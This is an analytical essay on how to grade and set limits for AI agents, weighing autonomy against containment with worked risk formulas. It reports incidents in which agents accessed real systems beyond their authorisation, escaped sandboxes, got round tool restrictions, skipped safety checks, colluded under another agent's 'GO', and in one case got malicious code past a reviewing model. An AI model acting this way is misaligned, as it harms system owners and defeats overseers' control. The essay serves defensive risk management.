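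Using several different models helps, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will fail independently. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents on entirely different models can still fail together if they respond to one another and defer to one another more under stress, because one agent then treats another's mistake as evidence. Compromises can also spread between agents through shared tools and credentials. An outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but it can spread to much of the group if the average is above one.

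### A supplier's mistake and a second disclosure

Anthropic's incidents had a different common cause, which was a mistake in how the tests were configured. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same outside partner had built all four tests. In each one, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the model had mistakenly been left connected to the open internet.

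That mistake affected both sides of the risk formula by removing the network barrier and making the instructions false. A model that relied on those instructions had reason to treat real systems as fair targets. According to SecurityWeek, the model in the fourth case treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in 1%. Its session ended only when it ran out of its computing budget, which still applied because it didn't depend on the network settings.

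Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about undiscovered cases, but four in 481 million isn't a barrier failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately made the search broad and most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access.

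Another set of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rates these cases as significantly less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal real-world effects. It gives few details, at the request of the organisations involved.

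The October cases don't show whether longer runs or more capable models made the behaviour more likely. They are useful mainly because they come from Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as from its evaluations, and so show that agents sometimes work around limits outside cybersecurity tests, although the consequences there have so far been much smaller.

### Ordinary security failures?

Many security engineers would say that none of this needs a new theory of risk. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the July incident a major operational failure. OpenAI took models trained to find security flaws and ran them in an environment not designed for hostile code, and it gave them all access to one shared component with a network connection. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break in, so they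 add further defences to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not do this.

The incident also can't be used to estimate how often a bug-fixing agent would fail in normal use, because the test conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use, set some token budgets far beyond those available to customers, and included tasks that may have been impossible. Afterwards, it measured how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure on the same tasks with a production setup, including the standing instructions and software that surround the model in its products. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI's report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

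But the reduction is in the model's tendency to act harmfully, which is the hazard, and doesn't make the sandbox any stronger. It may also protect less against a large group of agents than against a single one. If 100 times fewer agents had been willing to attack, about seven of the 700 would have remained, and one can be enough if it finds a gap and shares it.

Horatau describes the findings as "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in", which is a good argument against scoring the two separately. A shared component that causes no trouble with one model may be a serious weakness with another. The flaws were also ordinary, which is not very comforting. Horatau thinks most mid-size organisations would recognise them in their own systems, and many of those organisations are now deploying agents.

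Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Horatau is probably right about what went wrong in July, but the same engineering fixes may not be enough for the next model, and a containment grade should reflect that.

### Barriers that fail separately

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its own July incidents, in which it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as "a single layer of defense".

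Whether controls fail independently matters more than how many there are. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, that cause alone defeats both barriers once in 1,000 attempts. The pair is then about 11 times as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were independent.

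Adding a third barrier with the same weakness hardly helps. If it were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. With the shared password, they still fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. The company would reduce its risk far more by removing the shared cause than by adding another barrier.

OpenAI's planned changes follow this reasoning. The company now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set across the wider group of computers. It is also expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. It believes the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

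AI reviewers need the same scrutiny. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested. But a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and hidden instructions that fool one could fool the other. An operator can look for shared weaknesses by asking, for each pair of safeguards, which password, supplier, administrator or model could disable both.

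### What a score must change

If *c* rises with the review horizon and the agent's capability, a containment grade can't be a fixed property of the sandbox. It has to be reported with the model and the longest run that testers checked. If a company tested its coding agent's isolation over 10 steps, the resulting grade doesn't cover a run of 500 steps. A longer horizon should therefore lower the grade until the company runs new tests, just as a more capable model does.

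A numerical score should also calculate the risk separately for each set of conditions, then add the results:

expected harm = sum over conditions of [share of runs × chance of a harmful action × c × severity × reach]

Every factor inside the brackets takes its value for that condition. For the coding agent, the company could start with two conditions, ordinary runs and runs under attack, as in the table at the start of this section. The 3% share of runs under attack is a guess, and attackers can change it, so the company should also report the result for attacked runs separately. The chance of harm in an attacked run was 45%, which readers could not tell from the overall figure of 1.4%.

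Scores that add credits for each tenfold reduction in risk need a similar correction. In the example of an agent that searches for gaps, the chance of finding one rose from 0.02% over 10 steps to 1% over 500. The same isolation would earn 3.7 credits for the short run and 2 for the long one. Two barriers that share an important weakness should earn little more credit than one.

A lookup table can reflect the connection between autonomy and containment failures without precise probabilities. Moving from a 10-step to a 500-step horizon should raise the risk rating by more when nobody has tested the containment over long runs, or when the agent is good at finding security flaws. The table should have a separate entry for each group of agents that share a model, a credential or an internal service, since adding up their individual ratings would miss losses that hit all of them at once.

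## Whether strong containment can offset high autonomy

A joint score lets an operator offset a bad grade on one factor with a good grade on the other. In the earlier worked example, the coding agent had a 0.50% chance of causing harm with weak containment and a review every 10 steps. With strong containment and a review every 500 steps, the chance was 0.39%. On those numbers, a company that strengthens containment can let the agent take 50 times as many steps between reviews and still be slightly safer.

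Accepting higher autonomy in exchange for stronger containment is justified only under three conditions. The barrier must block the harm in question, which it doesn't when a faulty fix leaves by a permitted route. The company must have measured the barrier's failure probability with the same model and over runs of the same length. It must also be able to withstand any harm the barrier fails to stop. If a single failure would bankrupt the company, a 0.39% chance may be no more acceptable than a 0.50% chance.

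### Moving control from the reviewer to the environment

Microsoft made a version of this trade with its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs cloud systems. In August 2026, after the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft argued that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". It moved most of its controls on the agent into the runtime, the software environment around the model, where the agent can't change them. Four mistakes, none involving an attacker, prompted the redesign.

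| What the agent did | Control that addresses it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| When its access token expired during a test, it rebuilt the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens | Real credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine | Containment |
| It couldn't read images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet | The network blocks outgoing connections by default | Containment |
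| It came across a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored a copy, marked as off limits | Software removes secrets from tool output before the model sees it (an internal pilot) | Containment |
| It shut down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed and the case resembled an earlier one | A person approves every change | Autonomy |

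Containment does not prevent the last mistake, because the agent was allowed to shut down virtual machines. It shut one down when it should have stopped and asked. Microsoft calls this "Right authority, wrong action". The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes the same distinction with an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent's permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

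The redesign did allow more autonomy. Inside its virtual machine, the agent can run programs and install packages freely, and it can read production systems without asking. A failed deployment or a scheduled task can start an investigation with nobody in the chat. But every change to a production system still needs a person's approval, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would score each proposed action on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard could then let the agent restart an unresponsive test machine, but hold the same command for a person's approval if the target were a critical system. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design.

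So far, containment has allowed the agent more autonomy to investigate faults, but not to fix them. Microsoft reports no measured results, such as the number of approvals saved or the rate of harmful actions before and after the redesign. It does report two gaps that it recently closed. The agent could perform a blocked action through a different tool, and an outside tool server could expand its own functions without notice after Microsoft had connected it. The case shows that offsetting autonomy with containment is practical for some kinds of action, but not how much extra autonomy a given amount of containment can justify.

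### Losses that rollback cannot reach

Suppose the company also has an agent that pays suppliers and can send irrevocable bank transfers. Safeguards that work well for its bookkeeping are much less effective for its payments.

| Safeguard | Wrong entry in the accounts | Wrong transfer of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily review of the logs | Someone corrects it the next day | Someone finds out after the money has gone |
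| Backup of the accounts | Restores the entry | Restores the record, but not the money |
| Second signature before payment | Has no effect | Stops it if the signer notices |
| Bank refuses the agent's transfers above $1,000 | Has no effect | Makes it impossible as a single payment |

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, no amount of spending on detection and rollback can keep the worst irreversible losses within a set limit. The limit applies to the expected shortfall. In their example, this is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, and the institution tolerates $2,500.

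In their model, review and rollback shrink only the recoverable part of the loss, so the irreversible part remains even with an unlimited budget for both. An operator can calculate a minimum for it from the smallest irreversible loss (θ) and the highest probability (p) of such a loss in one session, across all the attacks the operator wants to withstand:

average loss in the worst 1% of sessions ≥ θ × min(1, p ÷ 0.01)

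In the example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so about 59 of every 10,000 sessions would include an irreversible transfer. The worst 1% is 100 sessions. If 59 of them lose at least $50,000 each, the average loss over all 100 is at least $29,500, about 12 times the limit. The simulated average was higher, at about $148,000, because many transfers were far above the minimum.

An operator can do this calculation before building anything, because it doesn't depend on how good the review is. If the result is above the limit, the only remedy left is prevention, which means making the action impossible for the agent. The cheapest acceptable design that Nagaraj and Lee found prevented about 99% of the irreversible actions, even though they assumed that prevention cost more than three times as much per unit as review or rollback.

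The result also depends on measuring the tail properly. In an earlier simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, adding review and rollback brought the 99th-percentile loss below $2,500, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never fell below that amount. The 99th percentile marks where the worst 1% begins, not how bad those sessions are. An operator who set a limit on the percentile could therefore have approved a deployment with unacceptable losses in its worst sessions.

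### When a reviewer can stop the action

The theorem depends on the assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that whether this is true depends on how a particular system is built, and that its operator has to defend the assumption. It is false when the action has to wait, as when a bank holds a transfer for a second signature. Software can also impose a wait. *MemTX* (2026), a design for managing what agents remember, gives the example of a refund that stays blocked until the agent's belief that the customer is eligible is confirmed or dropped. Reversible actions skip this check.

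If reviewers stop some share of the irreversible transfers, the minimum loss falls by the same share. Reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of these transfers to bring the simulated minimum loss from $148,000 to below $2,500. The 90% success rate that Nagaraj and Lee assume elsewhere would leave a loss of about $14,800. In their simulation where review could block irreversible actions, about 0.066% of sessions still ended in one at the highest level of review. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 irreversible losses.

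Mandatory approval can replace some prevention, but how much depends on the number of payments and what the signer knows. A signer who approves five transfers a week and phones the supplier whenever bank details change may well catch nearly every bad one. But comparing each payment with the invoice won't reveal the fraud if the attacker who misled the agent also forged the invoice.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend sending irreversible payments through a separate path that the agent doesn't control, with its own authorisation. In a two-factor rating, a bank's refusal to pay without a signature counts as containment because it holds even if nobody is watching, while the signer's judgement counts under autonomy.

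### From penalties to hard limits

Adding a large penalty to a score can discourage irreversible actions, but a good enough grade elsewhere can still outweigh it. A hard limit is a condition that no other grade can offset. Nagaraj and Lee compare the hard limit to something "not for sale" and the penalty to something "very expensive".

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first applies rules that block dangerous actions unconditionally. It then approves low-risk actions automatically and sends everything else to a person. Because the blocking rules run first, no approval rule can override them. Automatic approval also reduces the number of requests people review, which makes them less likely to approve requests by reflex.

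To write these rules, an operator has to know which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4. Its gate requires permission by default for R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the operator's existing rules. According to the paper, reversibility doesn't replace severity, because even an action that someone can compensate for may do serious harm first. Conversely, a routine email can't be unsent but rarely matters much. Nagaraj and Lee therefore require prevention only for irreversible harm that exceeds the operator's limit.

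Whether an action is reversible also depends on how far its effects have spread. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state of a file or database before an agent changes it, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee reversal once the effects reach outside the system. It recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't withdraw software that has already been released. So the coding agent's edits are reversible on the isolated machine, but may not be once customers install the fix.

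A limit on the worst losses can require stricter containment than a hard cap on the probability of catastrophe. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the institution also capped the probability of an irreversible catastrophe at one in a thousand sessions. Meeting that cap required making about 90% of irreversible actions impossible, while the $2,500 limit on the worst losses required about 99%. With other numbers, the probability cap could be stricter, so an operator should check both.

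### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that autonomy itself should be limited because the risks to people grow as users give up control. They reviewed agent products and research, listed the values at stake, such as accuracy, safety and privacy, and examined how increasing autonomy affects each one.

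Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, but more autonomy makes many of them worse. A model that gets a fact wrong may choose the wrong tool, and an agent that takes many steps can make further errors based on that choice. People who wrongly believe a system is reliable also check it less, which adds to the damage. At the highest level, an agent that can freely write and run code could override human control. Mitchell and her colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

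Feng and colleagues cite this paper but argue that autonomy is a design choice. If they are right, developers can build a capable agent and keep it at a lower level of autonomy, which is more a way of acting on Mitchell's conclusion than an objection to it.

A stronger objection is that more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk, as Anthropic's data on meeting reminders and medical records showed. Mitchell's argument is more convincing as a claim about one agent in one setting, where giving up control removes a chance to catch mistakes. The argument also rests on an analysis of values and examples, so it can't show how much risk each level of autonomy adds.

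The answer also depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. The paper's table gives the highest level to any agent that writes and runs new code, which would include the bug-fixing agent even if someone reviewed its work every ten steps. But the paper's argument is about agents that run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". By the second definition, an agent confined to an isolated machine isn't fully autonomous while the isolation holds. The proposed ban is then partly a demand for containment, and the disagreement is about whether any containment is reliable.

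### Whether sandboxing is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to resolve this disagreement. According to Green, many security specialists think the AI companies simply need better infrastructure, while many alignment researchers think a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually get around any sandbox, so developers have to ensure that it doesn't try to.

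Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies in the 2026 incidents had not contained their agents properly, so the incidents can't show whether good containment would have worked. He also doubts that anyone in charge of security at OpenAI had the authority to overrule its researchers. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot.

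But Green doesn't think better sandboxes would be enough, because useful agents need information. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but someone still has to inspect that traffic. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so another model has to inspect it. An operator who can't trust the agent has to trust the inspector, which is probably a cheaper and less capable model.

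Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check commands, but this check can fail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past it. Rehberger reports that the attack worked in about 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox with restricted network access.

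Green worries most about an agent that does harm without ever leaving its sandbox. During the OpenAI incident, one agent judged an attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" but changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A single message could hijack a personal agent that reads email and sends replies, and that agent could pass the same instructions on to others. Each agent would use only its permitted routes, so even perfect containment of each one wouldn't stop the attack from spreading.

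### Three positions on relying on isolation

The most optimistic position is that containment alone can be enough. Ken Huang, who chairs the AIVSS project, argues in *The Untrusted Tenant* that nobody can fully guarantee a model's safety, but an operator can enforce limits on what it reaches. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped as OpenAI's agents did. If so, July's escape is evidence of a weak sandbox more than of an unstoppable agent. Huang's argument is persuasive for actions that an agent does not need to take, but much weaker for actions that are part of its job, such as paying the right supplier.

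Others think that containment is enough only for models below some level of capability. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that using a virtual machine won't work and quotes tests by the security firm Trail of Bits in which GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of virtual machines. The tester concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills because it has too many features the agent can exploit, even a virtual display.

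The threshold also depends on the barrier. The hypervisors that Anthropic uses in its products have held so far, and a virtual machine without a display or other unnecessary features gives an agent fewer ways to escape. A claim that an agent is safe below a certain level of capability therefore applies to one model and one sandbox, and it needs a new test when either changes.

The third view is that an operator also needs evidence about how the model behaves when containment is weak. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic collects some of this evidence. The test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models.

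Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A cut that large would bring the rate down to about one case in a hundred. Anthropic designed the test situations to be tempting, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use. Even so, the results show that two models in the same faulty sandbox can carry very different risks, and a containment grade alone would not reflect that difference.

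This third view seems the best supported for agents that can find security flaws. But showing that a model stays inside its sandbox does little to rule out harm from Green's hijacked agent, which doesn't need to leave. Addressing that risk also requires limits on the permitted routes.

### The cost of making an agent harmless

An operator can always reduce risk by taking away an agent's access, but the agent may then be unable to do its job. Green notes that containment also makes good behaviour in tests less informative, because an agent sealed off from the world can easily tell that it is being tested.

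Suppose the company has 40 bugs a week, and each fix saves it $200. On the isolated machine, the agent can fix 30 of them, which saves $6,000. The other 10 require information from the live systems. If the agent does one 500-step run a week, the earlier figures give an expected harm of $1,390 with strong containment and $20,700 with weak containment. Giving the agent the developer's account would save another $2,000 a week but add about $19,300 of expected harm. The company would do better to export the relevant logs, without passwords or customer details, and copy them onto the isolated machine.

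If the contained agent could fix only two of the 40 bugs in isolation, it would save $400 a week and still cause $1,390 of expected harm. The company should either find a safe way to give it more information or not use it. In both cases, the isolated machine would score better on a rating based only on risk.

Anthropic describes the same pressure on a larger scale. Until recently, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but by May 2026 this was routine and had made its developers more productive. Anthropic argues that failures have become less likely, that the damage a failure could do has grown, and that companies give up more and more by not deploying agents. That is a good reason to spend more on containment, but it doesn't make an irreversible loss any easier to bear. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in finding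 that the benefits are worth the risk.

### The rule that each position implies

| Position | Form of rule | Coding agent on the isolated machine | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment can be enough | Free trade-off: any combination is acceptable if the total risk is low enough | 500 steps, if the barrier is strong enough | Transfers of any size, if the estimated risk is low enough |
| Containment is enough below some capability | Trade-off with hard limits | 500 steps, but only with a model that the barrier has held in tests | Small transfers alone, large ones only through a separate path |
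| Containment needs evidence about behaviour | Ceiling on autonomy, which good evidence can raise | 10 steps until the model has passed tests in weakened sandboxes | A person approves every transfer until there is similar evidence |

A free trade-off is reasonable when the operator can repair the worst possible harm and has measured how often the barrier fails. It is a poor rule for the payments agent because a low estimated probability of harm could justify allowing a transfer large enough to ruin the company. Mitchell and her colleagues hold a stricter version of the last position, in which no evidence would justify raising the ceiling to full autonomy.

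For most business agents, a trade-off with hard limits seems the most sensible rule. It lets the company benefit from better containment without relying on an average to rule out a disaster. A hard limit is justified when the model is good at finding security flaws, because the barrier's failure rate is then hardest to know. The company could let a model with weak hacking skills work for 500 steps on the isolated machine, and limit a more skilled one to 10 until it had tested both the machine and the model.

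## How operators can set thresholds

A trade-off with hard limits needs numbers before anyone can apply it. The company has to decide how much harm it will tolerate from its coding agent, then work out how many steps the agent may take between human checks. It can do this in six steps:

1. List the harms the agent could cause.
2. Set a tolerance for each harm.
3. Apply hard limits to the harms that nothing may offset.
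4. Estimate the per-step hazard *h* and the barrier failure probability *c*, with a range for each.
5. Solve for the longest review horizon that meets every tolerance.
6. Choose between a shorter horizon and stronger containment by comparing their costs.

### From a list of harms to hard limits

The list should separate harms by the route they take, because no single barrier covers every route. Each tolerance needs a unit, such as per run or per year, and a note of who would bear the harm.

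| Harm from the coding agent | Who bears it | Tolerance | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wipes its working copy | The company | 1 run in 10 | Restores the copy |
| It escapes onto the company's network | The company | 1 run in 1,000 | Limits the horizon and strengthens the barrier |
| It leaves a serious security hole in a fix | The company and its customers | 1 run in 1,000 | Limits the horizon and reviews the fix |
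| It deletes the customers' database | Mostly the customers | None | Gives it no credential that can delete |

These tolerances are illustrative. Data can show how often a harm occurs, but how much of it to accept is a value judgement, so somebody has to be responsible for each one. Nagaraj and Lee would have the finance department set the limit on financial loss, the security or privacy office the limit on exposed data, and the compliance department the limit on breaches of rules. Only a risk committee or the board could accept more of one harm in return for less of another. The board, the lawyers or a regulator would set the hard limits.

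Operators apply hard limits before making the estimates because the limits don't depend on them. One example is Meta's "Rule of Two", which the FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* recommends for a first look at any agent. In one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. When the coding agent uses the developer's account, it has all three, because it reads bug reports from strangers, holds production passwords and can change live systems.

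Operators can apply the rule quickly because they don't have to estimate probabilities. It is also coarse, since access to one private calendar counts the same as access to every customer's records.

A small tolerance can't replace a hard limit when an agent runs very often. If an agent ran a million sessions a year, Nagaraj and Lee's cap of one irreversible catastrophe per thousand sessions would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year.

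### Solving for the review horizon

If a barrier can fail independently at each step, the earlier formula gives the chance of harm in a run of T steps. The company wants this chance to stay within its tolerance, written ε:

1 − (1 − hc)ᵀ ≤ ε

When ε is small, the left side is close to T × h × c, which gives the permitted horizon:

T ≈ ε ÷ (h × c)

If the tolerance and the hazard are both 0.001, the agent may take about 100 steps between checks when c is 0.01, but only 2 when c is 0.5.

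The limits are nearly the same, at 105 steps and 2 steps, for a barrier that either works or fails for the whole run. The limits for the two kinds of barrier differ sharply only when c is close to ε or below it. If c is no larger than ε, the whole-run formula sets no limit on the length of a run. An operator shouldn't rely on that, because a longer run gives the agent more time to find a gap.

The horizon is only as good as the estimate of c.

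| Believed c | Permitted horizon | Correct horizon if c is ten times worse | Chance of harm per run if the company keeps the old horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 100 steps | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 10 steps | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 step (c can't exceed 1) | 0.2% |

A company that wrongly believes a barrier is strong runs ten times the risk it agreed to. The failure of a barrier that everyone knows is weak adds much less risk beyond what the company expected, so operators should spend most of their testing effort on the barriers they trust most.

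Using ranges for h and c shows how uncertain the horizon is. If the company thinks h lies between 0.0003 and 0.003, and c between 0.003 and 0.03, the permitted horizon is anywhere from 11 to about 1,100 steps. The company should use 11 unless the harm is easy to repair. It can estimate h from its logs by counting the harmful actions that a barrier blocked or a person reversed, then dividing by the number of consequential steps. This estimate leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, so the top of the range for h should be well above it.

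Each harm on the list has its own permitted horizon, and the shortest one applies. Containment doesn't stop a security hole in a finished fix, so c is 1 for that harm. If one step in 200,000 adds a serious hole that the reviewer then misses, the permitted horizon for that harm is 0.001 × 200,000, or 200 steps, and a better sandbox can't raise the overall limit above that.

### Less autonomy or more containment

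Once the company knows which horizon each barrier permits, it can compare costs. Suppose the agent takes 500 consequential steps a week and the hazard is 0.001. Each check costs $30 in interrupted work, plus reading time. The total reading time is the same however the company divides the work. An escape costs $100,000, as in the earlier example.

| c | Permitted horizon | Weekly cost of checks | Weekly cost of barrier | Chance of an escape in a week | Weekly total, with expected loss from escapes |
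|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | $7,500 | $0 | 22% | $29,600 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | $1,500 | $300 | 4.9% | $6,700 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | $150 | $1,000 | 0.5% | $1,650 |
| 0.001 | 200 steps | $90 | $3,000 | 0.05% | $3,140 |

The third option is the cheapest. The fourth costs $2,000 a week more for the barrier but saves only $60 in checks and $450 in expected losses, partly because the risk of security holes keeps the horizon from rising above 200.

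The table also shows that the formula doesn't limit the total risk across runs. All four options keep the chance of an escape within one in a thousand per run, but the weekly chance ranges from 0.05% to 22%, because the weakest barrier requires 250 short runs a week. A limit per run protects someone who depends on a single run, such as a customer waiting for one fix, but the company also needs a limit per week or per year.

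Shorter horizons don't help meet that second limit if the reviewer only looks at steps the agent has already taken. The company has to lower the hazard, strengthen the barrier or give the agent less work. For example, keeping the weekly chance of an escape at 1% or less requires c to be at most 0.01 ÷ (500 × 0.001) = 0.02, which rules out the first two options.

The FAIR Institute makes a similar comparison for an agent that checks suppliers' security and emails them about problems. It estimates that $80,000 of controls, including a person who sends each email, would cut the yearly loss from $12 million to under $50,000 and keep 90% of the productivity gain. The figures are illustrative. The agent scans 500 suppliers a day and 0.5% of the scans go wrong, which makes 2.5 bad emails a day, but the calculation mistakenly uses 2.5 a week. Correcting this would make the untreated loss several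 times larger, which strengthens the case for the controls. The $50,000 estimate is more doubtful because it assumes that a person with a long queue of drafts will catch almost every bad one.

### How much evidence a tolerance demands

An agent that has never caused harm may only have been lucky. After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. For example, 100 clean tests of a barrier rule out only failure rates above about 3%. To support a tolerance of 0.001, the company therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs, and for one in a million it needs about 3 million. If one run fails, supporting the 0.001 tolerance takes about 4,700 runs in total.

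The coding agent takes 500 steps a week in runs of 100, so it completes 260 runs a year. It would need more than 11 years of clean runs to support a tolerance of 0.001. The company will replace the model long before then, and the count starts over with each new model.

Testing the agent and the barrier separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If the company sees 3,000 consequential steps without a harmful action, the upper bound on h is 0.001. If 300 deliberate attempts to break the barrier all fail, the upper bound on c is 0.01. Together, these bounds support a tolerance of 0.001 for a 100-step run, using 30 runs and 300 attacks instead of 3,000 runs.

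However, multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the attempts on the barrier resemble the circumstances in which the agent would act harmfully. This may not hold, because an attack that makes the agent misbehave may also weaken the barrier. The combined result is also slightly less certain, because either bound could be wrong.

The company can also give the agent more autonomy if the barrier holds up in more tests. For example, if the company wants to be safe even when h is as high as 0.003, 100 failed attempts to breach the barrier, with no successes, put the upper bound on c at 0.03 and the permitted horizon at 11 steps. After 300 such attempts, the bound is 0.01 and the horizon is 33 steps. The company can therefore compare the cost of 200 more attempts with the value of running the agent three times as long between checks.

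### When counting clean runs fails

This method doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Few operators could run 3 million realistic tests, and a test realistic enough to permit a catastrophe might cause one. The runs also wouldn't be independent, because they would share the flaws of the same model and sandbox. Even 3 million clean runs are poor evidence about an input that none of them contained, and an attacker will look for such an input.

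Another problem is that adaptive agents may behave differently in tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, adds that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say the resulting gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

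The best replacement is to remove the agent's ability to cause the harm. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a credential lacks permission to delete, and the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. The audit still has to cover every other way the agent could cause the same harm.

Where the agent needs the ability, an operator can measure how much effort an attack takes. Nagaraj and Lee suggest planning for every attack within a given adversary budget, which includes the skill required and the risk of getting caught. Testers should then look for easy, broad attacks as well as the most spectacular one. They need enough skill to find such attacks, independence from the team that deploys the agent, and the authority to block its deployment. Others can check and later improve on a finding such as "two specialists failed to break out in four weeks", although it isn't a probability.

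Companies can also learn about a hazard from near misses, without suffering any harm. If a barrier blocks 2 attempts to reach the network one month and 40 the next, the company has a reason to stop the agent even though nothing got through.

None of these methods can show that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million. For catastrophic harms, the operator should replace the numerical tolerance with a requirement, such as "the agent has no route to the payment system".

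### The set of acceptable configurations

An operator with several safeguards can often meet its tolerances in more than one way. Nagaraj and Lee therefore describe an agent's risk by the set of safeguard configurations that would make it acceptable. In their simulation, an institution could choose any level from 0 to 3 for each of two safeguards: human review, and a combination of rollback and limits on reach. A configuration was acceptable if it stayed within separate limits on financial loss, exposed data and compliance breaches, and within the cap on irreversible catastrophes.

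Fifty-three percent of the configurations were acceptable. None with a review level below about 1 were acceptable, however much rollback the institution added, because in this simulation only review could stop an irreversible action. A single risk score would not show this minimum review level.

With an adversary 1.5 times as strong, the acceptable share of configurations fell to 38%. More than a quarter of those that had looked acceptable no longer were. They were near the edge of the acceptable set, where the cheapest acceptable configuration will also be. Choosing a configuration that remains acceptable against the stronger adversary is safer, even if it costs more. The percentages aren't probabilities, and they would change if the levels ran from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 3.

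The 53% figure also depends on limiting the 99th-percentile loss. When Nagaraj and Lee instead limited the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, no configuration was acceptable until they added prevention as a third safeguard.

Operators can also use the method to calculate how changing each tolerance would affect cost. In the example with all three safeguards, the cheapest acceptable configuration costs 8.88 in arbitrary units. Halving the limit on exposed data would add about 0.83, and halving it again would add the same amount. Slightly loosening the cap on catastrophes would save nothing, because the limit on financial loss already requires more prevention than the cap does. A risk committee could use these figures to see which tolerances are worth debating.

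### Tiers, types of action and expiry dates

Once the company has set its limits, it has to write them down in a form that people and software can follow. The simplest form is a fixed cut-off, as in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, where a single high grade puts an agent in the strictest tier. Cut-offs are easy to audit, but one tier covers everything an agent does, so reading a file and deleting a database fall under the same rules. In ARC, a group of agents also gets the tier of its riskiest member.

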